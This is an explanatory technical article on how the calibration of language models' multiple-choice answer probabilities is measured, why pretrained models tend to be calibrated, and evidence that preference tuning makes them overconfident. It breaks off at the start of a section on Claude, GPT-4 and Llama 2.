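# Token-probability calibration of language models before and after preference tuning

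## How the calibration of answer probabilities is measured

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to every option. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. Models trained only on plain text are often close to calibrated. After further training on human judgements of which responses are better, they usually give their answers more probability than their accuracy warrants. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports this change across several models and tuning methods. The size of the change depends partly on how it is measured, which differs from paper to paper.

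### From a question to a probability

Suppose a model receives this text:

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Earth
Answer:

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score as a candidate for the next position. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

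$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "Answer:", most of the probability should fall on the tokens A, B, C and D, but some goes elsewhere, perhaps to a line break or the word "The". Researchers usually discard that remainder, as Xiao and colleagues do, by dividing each label's probability by the total for the four labels, so that the four numbers add up to one. The result is the answer probability of each option, and the largest of the four is the model's confidence. The table shows this calculation for invented logits, with a fifth of the probability outside the four labels.

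| Option | Logit | Probability among all tokens | Answer probability | Answer probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| B | 3 | 0.515 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| C | 0 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| D | 1 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.167 |

The last column brings in the temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

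A temperature of 2 lowers the model's confidence in Mercury from 0.64 to 0.46, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.86. At very high temperatures, the probabilities of all four options approach 0.25. As the temperature nears zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. The order of the options never changes, so temperature affects a model's confidence but not its accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) also shows that the same result can be obtained without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising. This helps with commercial models whose interfaces return only log-probabilities. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, chooses a single $T$ using a set of held-out questions.

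In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argue that a model has to see the options before it chooses. Otherwise its probability is split between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither number measures how likely Washington is to be the answer. When the options are lettered, each one corresponds to a single token. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the whole answer. The study also uses lettered options for true/false questions. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the first label.

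A model can also state its confidence in words, by writing "I am 90% sure", but the number it writes need not match the probability of any label token. A finding about the calibration of written percentages therefore does not establish the calibration of answer probabilities, or vice versa. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to write a percentage, in steps of ten, for how confidently it could answer a question. They saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a numerical output added to the network.

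Reading a probability off the label token also assumes that the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of "B" at the end is conditional on that reasoning. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a model can seldom predict which answer its reasoning will lead to on hard mathematical problems, so the probabilities before and after the reasoning can be very different.

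### The training stages

Pretraining fits a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model trained only this way is called a pretrained model, or base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. The model learns to answer a question, whereas a pretrained model might have continued it with more questions.

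Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. A separate network, called the reward model or preference model, is trained to score responses so that the difference $\Delta$ between two scores predicts which response people prefer. The predicted probability that they prefer the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. It directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

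The preference model can be calibrated too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure behind the tuned model that Kadavath and colleagues tested. It compares the preference model's score differences with human choices and finds that they match well, at least on data like the training data. But these scores predict which response people will like. Neither RLHF nor DPO contains a term that compares the probability of the label "B" with how often "B" is correct.

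Calibration matters for a proposal by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues about how to use language models safely. Their *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the world. A user supplies some observations, such as the start of a research report, and the model returns a distribution over what would come next, which should reflect the states of the world that are most likely under the model given those observations. Anyone who acts on this distribution relies on outcomes with a stated probability of 70% happening about 70% of the time. However, the models in chat products are tuned, and Hubinger and colleagues call it "highly uncertain" whether RLHF disrupts their picture. They list as an open problem how much of the original pretrained distribution can be recovered from a model after RLHF. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a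 thesis on preference training, offers a theoretical reason for hope, because it describes the distribution that maximises the RLHF objective as the pretrained model conditioned on the reward model. The thesis distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the models RLHF produces in practice are best seen as conditioned predictors. Multiple-choice questions can test a small part of that claim because they have an answer key.

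### Calibration for the top answer and for every option

The definition in most common use concerns only the option that the model ranks first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. No test set has enough answers at each exact confidence to check this value by value, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots one point or bar for each bin, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. An overconfident model falls below it, for example when only 70% of its answers at a confidence of 0.9 are right.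 Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

A stricter definition requires calibration for every option, including those the model ranks lower. A model can be calibrated for its top answer and still fail this stricter test. For example, a model might always assign 0.7 to its first choice, 0.3 to its second and 0 to the other two. If its first choice is right 70% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated for the top answer. But if the right answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options when the first choice is wrong, the options at 0.3 are right only 10% of the time, and so are the options at 0.

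Kadavath and colleagues pool the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, in one diagram. Xiao and colleagues also use classwise calibration, which checks each letter separately. For example, C should be the correct answer to 40% of the questions where the model gives C a probability of 0.4. If a model gives too much probability to A and too little to D, pooling can hide both errors.

### Expected calibration error

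The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ has accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.55, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Papers report this as 0.12 or 12%.

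An ECE of 0.12 does not show which confidence levels the error comes from or, because the formula takes absolute values, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. In this example, all of the error is overconfidence among the most confident answers. Binning can also hide error entirely. Suppose that 34 of the 40 answers at 0.55 were right. The model would then be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and with two bins the ECE would rise to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. With all 100 answers in a single bin, however, the mean confidence would be 0.79, the accuracy 79%, and the ECE zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) warns of this cancellation, which makes it hard to judge whether a lower ECE reflects a better model or bins that happen to hide the error.

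### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't use bins. Lower scores are better, and the score for the original 100 answers is 0.2355.

Calibration error contributes 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.024 to that figure. The remaining 0.2115 is what the score would be if the model had given its first group 0.75 instead of 0.95. This remainder is 0.2211, which comes from 67% of the answers being right and 33% wrong, minus 0.0096 for discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The 0.0096 is subtracted because the model separated a group with 75% accuracy from a group with 55%.

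The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The example has 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 810 pairs and the two tie in 1,071, so the AUROC is 0.61. Lowering the 0.95 confidences to 0.75 would remove all of the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.61, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

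A model can thus be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 25% on every option of every question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it is right a quarter of the time, as its probabilities imply, and its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Another model might answer 100 questions, getting 50 right with a confidence of 0.99 and 50 wrong with a confidence of 0.90. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because a threshold at 0.95 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but its ECE is 0.455 when the two groups are in separate bins.

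The Brier score reflects both properties, but a model that is usually wrong can still score well if its confidence is also low. The model that puts 25% on everything scores 0.1875, better than the 0.2355 of the model that got 67 answers out of 100 right. Kadavath and colleagues found this problem with programming tasks, where a low Brier score was nearly trivial for their small models because they almost never produced a working solution. Some authors avoid the problem by summing the squared differences over all options, which gives the 25% model a score of 0.75, where a perfect model would score zero. Reports of a Brier score should therefore include its definition and the model's accuracy.

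### Why ECE figures from different papers do not compare directly

The formula for ECE doesn't specify how to choose the bins, and the choice affects the estimate. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, which became the most common practice. Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. When a model is overconfident, most of its answers fall into the top one or two equal-width bins, and the others hold too few answers to give stable estimates. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration error they could compute, and found that equal-count bins gave consistently closer estimates.

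ECE also depends on which answer options are included. Kadavath and colleagues draw their diagrams from all options but compute ECE from top answers only, to match other work, so the diagrams and the ECE values describe different quantities. They note that using only top answers makes the ECE larger. Computing ECE class by class can change the figure more than changing the model does. Nixon and colleagues tested an image classifier on ImageNet and found an ordinary ECE of 0.067 and a classwise ECE of 0.224. After one method of recalibration, the ordinary ECE fell to 0.015, but the classwise ECE was still 0.181. That test had a thousand classes and a multiple-choice question has four letters, so the discrepancy should be smaller for language models, though there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

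Small test sets inflate ECE because absolute gaps cannot be negative, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If 200 answers fall evenly into 15 bins, each bin holds about 13. Even when every answer in a bin has a true 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will typically miss 80% by around nine points, so a perfectly calibrated model shows a sizeable ECE. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Those thresholds apply to their simulated setting and a squared version of the error, but their order of magnitude suggests caution when reading ECE values from a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

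The upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models. A small test set will therefore inflate the pretrained model's ECE more than the tuned model's, so the measured gap between them will tend to be smaller than the real one.

Bias in the estimator can also change which recalibration method appears best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods, including temperature scaling, on ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as choosing by their reference estimate for only three of the classifiers, compared with seven for a less biased estimator.

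Measured calibration also depends on the prompt. The pretrained models of Kadavath and colleagues were better calibrated when the prompt put five solved examples before the question (five-shot) than when it gave the question alone (zero-shot). Their calibration became markedly worse when one option was replaced with "none of the above", which the models chose too seldom. Kadavath and colleagues' prompt lists the question and the choices, while the one Xiao and colleagues use for Llama-family models adds a system message, an instruction placed ahead of the question, that tells the model to respond with a single letter. The same model could have an ECE of 5% in one of these set-ups and 10% in the other. The safest comparisons are those in which one team gave the pretrained and tuned versions of a model the same questions in the same format and binned both sets of answers by the same rule.

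## Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

The usual explanation for the calibration of pretrained models is that the training loss penalises miscalibration indirectly, even though nothing in pretraining compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could lower its loss just by correcting them. Part of this explanation can be proved, but the rest is a conjecture about how neural networks train.

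### The argument from log loss

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, also called log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probability. Suppose that a certain token follows a certain text with true probability $q$, and the model gives it probability $p$. Counting only whether that token appears, the expected loss and its slope are

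$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. Over a whole vocabulary, the true conditional distribution likewise has the lowest expected loss. A model that had learned this distribution would be calibrated. Many other objectives lack this property. If a model received one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, giving its top option 0.99 when the true probability was 0.6 would not lower its expected score.

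No real model reaches the true distribution, so the argument also has to cover imperfect ones. Suppose that only 60% of the answers to which a model gives 0.7 are right. Lowering every 0.7 to 0.6 would cut the average log loss on these answers from 0.696 to 0.673, without any new information about individual questions. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model making yes/no predictions is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its probabilities lowers its expected loss. Among cases given a probability of $v$, the prediction that minimizes a proper loss is the frequency with which the outcome happens, so replacing $v$ with that frequency lowers the loss unless the two are already equal. A calibrated model can still have a loss far above the minimum, for instance if it predicts the overall average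 for every case.

Minimising log loss doesn't guarantee that a trained model is calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression. Half of the cases have the label 0 and inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, the label is 1 half of the time, whatever the input. But logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve that rises throughout the overlap, giving a probability of about 0.8 near the upper end, where the correct probability is 0.5. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot represent that shape.

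A deep network can represent such corrections, since a few extra layers can compute a simple function of its output. As a heuristic, Błasiok and colleagues suggest that further training would probably have found any correction this simple that noticeably lowered the loss. Their main theorem covers corrections that change gradually with the predicted probability. It shows that the most these corrections could reduce a model's loss bounds its calibration error from above and below. A model that they would barely improve is therefore close to calibrated, but the theorem does not show that training produces such a model.

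The heuristic also has to explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were badly calibrated despite training on cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues point to the difference between training data and new data. Those classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their loss on the training images was a poor predictor of their loss on new ones. Language models train on huge datasets, often in a single pass, so the two losses are nearly equal. Their developers also watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas builders of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate improves, even if the held-out loss is getting worse.

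A derivation by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, shows how small a correction can be. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, then renormalise. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the log loss is

$$\hat p(A) - p(A),$$

the model's total probability for $A$ minus the share of real text that falls in $A$. If the model gives the set 30% and its real share is 25%, making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Training would have to find only one number to remove this error. The check is a weak one, though. Kalai and colleagues note that a model giving every text the same probability would pass it without having learned anything about the language.

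Pretraining leaves some miscalibration that could still be corrected. When a model generates a long text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors accumulate. The text then becomes either more random or less random than the model's loss on real text would imply. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, adjusting a single parameter both corrects this drift and improves the model's fit. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives a procedure that makes such corrections one position at a time, and each correction lowers the log loss. A model that answers with a single letter has no generated text in which errors could accumulate, so the argument that pretraining produces calibration is stronger in that case.

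### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

These arguments are about predicting which text comes next, and people write many false things. Kalai and colleagues note that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Suppose that 80% of writers give the popular answer to each of 100 questions, but the popular answer is right for only 60 of them. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would give each popular answer a confidence of 0.8 and be right 60% of the time. It would have the lowest possible log loss on the text, but its ECE against the answer key would be 0.20.

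Two commenters raised a version of this objection on dynomight's (2023) post *Are language models good at making predictions?* The post tested probabilities that GPT-4 wrote out for 5,000 prediction-market questions, and found that events GPT-4 put at 80% happened 60–75% of the time. Sune accepted that log loss would explain calibration if someone had the model continue a story many times and counted how often it ended a certain way. But Sune argued that a probability the model writes out should be calibrated only if the people who wrote predictions in the training data were calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely. justinpombrio added that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a pretrained model would reproduce the rounding, which would limit its calibration.

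The objection is strongest against written percentages, which a model learns from people's own statements of confidence. But it learns letter probabilities from how often each letter appears as the answer in similar texts. Someone who writes "B" with misplaced certainty still adds only one "B" to the corpus, so calibration depends on how often the letters in those texts are right. If the prompt looks like an exam, and most exams in the corpus come with correct answer keys, predicting the text is nearly the same task as predicting the truth.

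Poor human calibration therefore need not carry over to the model. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares language models with people on the same questions and finds that the models tend to be better calibrated on most measures of uncertainty. The comparison includes tuned models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. It also can't rule out that models and people share errors on other questions. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their experiments do not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

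### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

The fullest theoretical treatment is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple. It extends the argument to written answers and tries to state when calibration should appear. A model might answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of a single token doesn't measure its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues group the model's possible responses by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The highest total is the model's confidence. Multiple-choice questions are a special case in which each group consists of one letter.

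They then define a family of corrections, each of which assigns a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 to every level of confidence. The correction multiplies the probability of each response in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$ and renormalises. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, multiplying by 0.643 and renormalising brings 0.7 down to 0.6. They prove that the model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no correction in this family lowers its log loss. This extends the result for yes/no predictions to whole responses.

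Applying this to real models is a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a pretrained model has already made any correction that was easy for it to learn. In support, they cite a theorem that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those corrections. The theorem covers an idealised training process that finds the best network of a given size, and no one has proved the corresponding claim for the way language models are actually trained.

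Whether a correction is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. It produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to change the probability of the first token before any answer exists. Let $g$ be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group, given the text so far and the candidate next token. The corrected probability of that token is then proportional to

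$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g\bigr).$$

In the example, a first token "Paris" settles the answer, so $g = 1$ and the weight is 0.643. A first token "Rome" gives $g = 0$ and a weight of 1. After "It's", the answer is still open, and if $g$ is still 0.7, the weight is 0.75. Computing the weight from $g$ is easy, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do it. Estimating $g$ is harder, because the model has to predict which answer its own response will give.

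This leads to their main prediction, that a pretrained model should be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers. They measure ease of learning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expect the model to be calibrated if a LoRA adapter can learn to output straight away the distribution of answers the full model would eventually give. The test needs no answer key, because the adapter has to match the model's own answers, right or wrong.

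The prediction covers only the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers would require a family of corrections that is, in general, too large for a model to learn. Strictly, the theory also assumes that the model was trained on the same distribution of questions and right answers that it is tested on. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the pretraining corpus is varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each benchmark. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where miscalibration would not contradict the theory. The objection about human error remains for questions on which the corpus and the answer key disagree.

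### Tests of the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia or factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two of mathematical problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2). For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, rather than reading letter probabilities. For the mathematical problems, they mostly compared final answers as strings, and in other cases another language model judged which responses agreed. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and a question counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

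Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a single sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

One comparison tested the pretrained Mistral-7B and two versions of it from the Zephyr project, one after SFT alone and one after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated when it answered in full sentences, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated. This is consistent with the theory, because SFT minimises the same log loss as pretraining and DPO does not. The result also suggests that learning to answer in the style of an assistant is not enough to spoil calibration, since the SFT version had learned that too.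 But the result comes from a single model lineage, and under the theory preference tuning removes the reason to expect calibration without necessarily causing miscalibration.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, also disrupted calibration on the mathematical problems, this time by making the pretrained models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but the model's responses often reached other answers too. If 30 of 50 responses agree, the confidence is 0.6, which is far too low if such answers are nearly always right. The same pretrained models were calibrated on this kind of problem when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

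The LoRA test fits this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters for five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with each of three response styles on GSM8K. They measured how far each adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers. The models whose answers the adapters predicted closely were also the well-calibrated ones. The prediction errors were large when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of fifteen points from one family of models and one dataset, and something else about written reasoning could make the answers both hard to predict and miscalibrated.

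### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

A letter's probability after a chain of reasoning behaves very differently from the sampled confidence, because it is conditional on that one chain. If $r$ stands for the reasoning, the overall probability of answering B is

$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{B} \mid \text{question}, r).$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of reasoning end by arguing for B and 40% by arguing for C. After a chain that concludes "so the answer must be", the model might give the matching letter a probability of 0.99 in either case. A single chain would then show a confidence of 0.99, although the model would choose B only about 60% of the time. The last token's probability leaves out the uncertainty about which answer the reasoning will support, while sampling many chains, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, captures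 it. Written reasoning can therefore cause overconfidence when measured from the last token and underconfidence when measured across many chains.

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on seven chat models using MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Average confidence rose after reasoning in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The table gives each model's ECE on all questions and on those where it chose the same option both times.

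| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
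| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The overall error fell for the two OpenAI models. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which can offset some of the extra confidence. The last two columns remove that effect by holding the chosen option fixed, so that accuracy cannot change. In those columns, the error rose for all seven models.

The final probability still carries some information. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model followed a coherent but mistaken argument to the wrong letter and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. In another, the question asked which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, and the model's reasoning described all four as symptoms. The model still chose the right letter, and the reasoning raised its confidence by about ten points despite not supporting that answer.

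These models were all tuned, so the results do not show how large the effect would be in pretrained ones. They do matter for comparisons that include reasoning models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compares pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but for the reasoning models it uses the probability of the letter that follows the reasoning, so those figures measure a different quantity from the ones for pretrained models.

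### Lettered questions and the effect of format

The first broad evidence that pretrained models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions dates from 2022, before this theory existed. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The questions had lettered options, and the models answered without written reasoning. The questions came from BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tasks), MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY (reading comprehension with long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

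The largest model was well calibrated on all five benchmarks. LogiQA was hard for it, but its probabilities reflected the difficulty. Across the tasks in BIG-bench, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. The result on TruthfulQA is more surprising, because one might expect a model calibrated to human writing to favour popular errors there. One possible reason is that lettered options make the text look like an exam, and exam answer keys are usually right. The experiment did not test this explanation.

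Calibration also improved with model size in almost all cases, which is harder to explain than the gain from solved examples. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they sampled answers and grouped them by meaning, though they acknowledge that several multiple-choice studies did. Their condition about a model predicting its own answer cannot explain the difference, because a model that answers with a letter has its distribution of answers available at the first token. Small models may handle the lettered format less well, but neither study isolates that cause.

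For the true/false questions, Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one random wrong answer to each BIG-bench question, and asked the model separately whether each was correct. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident in the tails. Answers with a P(True) close to 1 were true less often than predicted, and those with a P(True) close to 0 were true more often than predicted.

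Judging its own answers was harder for the model than judging answers written by people. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues observe that the examples improved calibration more than AUROC. So the model could already rank its answers to some extent, and the examples mostly changed the level of the probabilities, without any training.

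Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too seldom, and solved examples did not fix this. With that phrase as option D, accuracy on MMLU also fell sharply, and raising the number of examples from 5 to 20 did not help. Kadavath and colleagues had added the phrase because it requires a model to judge whether each of the other answers is right, while a question with four concrete answers only requires the model to compare them. Under the theory, the model may also have learned how often the phrase is the right answer in real exams. If that is less often than in this altered test, the model would choose it too seldom here.

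Newer pretrained models can be poorly calibrated in other formats. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' messages by what the user wanted. It measured confidence as the summed log-probability of each label's tokens, which depends partly on the label's length. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.396, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.220. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested both models, and found that nearly all the pretrained models in their study were well calibrated on short answers to trivia and mathematical questions. A pretrained model's calibration thus depends on the question format and how confidence is measured, as well as on its training.

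## How much calibration worsens after preference tuning

The best-known evidence that tuning worsens calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One shows the pretrained GPT-4 and the other shows the tuned version, both on the same subset of MMLU. The second diagram is labeled "ppo", short for proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF.

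The horizontal axis shows the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D on every question, grouped into bins. Each question contributes four values, one for the right option and three for the wrong ones. The vertical axis shows the share of options in each bin that were right. The ECE is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the tuned one, an increase of about tenfold.

The caption does not identify the subset, and neither it nor the passage about the plots gives the number of questions, the prompt or any result after temperature scaling. An ECE as low as 0.007 suggests that the test was fairly large, since small tests inflate ECE. The missing temperature-scaling result is a more serious gap, because without it readers cannot tell from the plots whether the tuned model's probabilities were just too extreme or had changed in some other way.

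The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 also understates its overconfidence, because it averages over all four options. The four probabilities add up to one and exactly one option is right, so any excess on the first choice means an equal shortfall on the other three. If a model is overconfident by 10 points in its top answers, the gaps add up to 20 points over four options, and the ECE is about 0.05. A model that put all of its probability on one option every time, and was right 86% of the time, would have an ECE of 0.07. OpenAI reports that the pretrained GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five solved examples, and that the pretrained and tuned versions did equally well on multiple-choice exams. If accuracy on the subset was similar, the tuned model's ECE was as high as that of a model that always put all of its probability on one option.

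OpenAI's web announcement, *GPT-4*, attributes the model's loss of calibration to "our current post-training process", which leaves open whether a different process would have the same effect. More than three years later, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the GPT-4 technical report for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. The report's evidence is weak support for such a broad claim, because it consists of two plots of one model whose training OpenAI kept secret.

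### The released GPT-4 on medical exams

A test from the same month seems at first to contradict the plots. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 2,549 questions from official practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

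The 93% figure is for the tuned, text-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released to the public. Nori and colleagues also had access to the pretrained GPT-4, but they report only its accuracy, which was generally three to five points higher than the released model's. Without a calibration curve for the pretrained model, the study cannot show how much tuning worsened calibration.

The method was close to the standard one. The model answered with a single letter, and the researchers added the same large number to the logit of every valid letter. This forces the model to choose a valid letter but leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, so it has the same effect as renormalising over those letters. The researchers then measured calibration using only the probability of the chosen letter, whereas OpenAI had pooled the probabilities of all four.

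A three-point gap in one bin does not rule out a much larger error in other bins. GPT-4's overall accuracy on these exams was between 84% and 87%, depending on the exam and the number of solved examples, so its answers outside the 0.96 bin must have been right less than 93% of the time. The text does not give the model's confidence in those answers. The comparison with GPT-3.5 shows that released models from one company can differ in calibration by far more than the two GPT-4 plots do.

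### Short answers from Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 2

For Anthropic's chat models, the evidence from this period is less direct, because outside researchers could not see the logits. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) estimated the probabilities by sampling. It asked each question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

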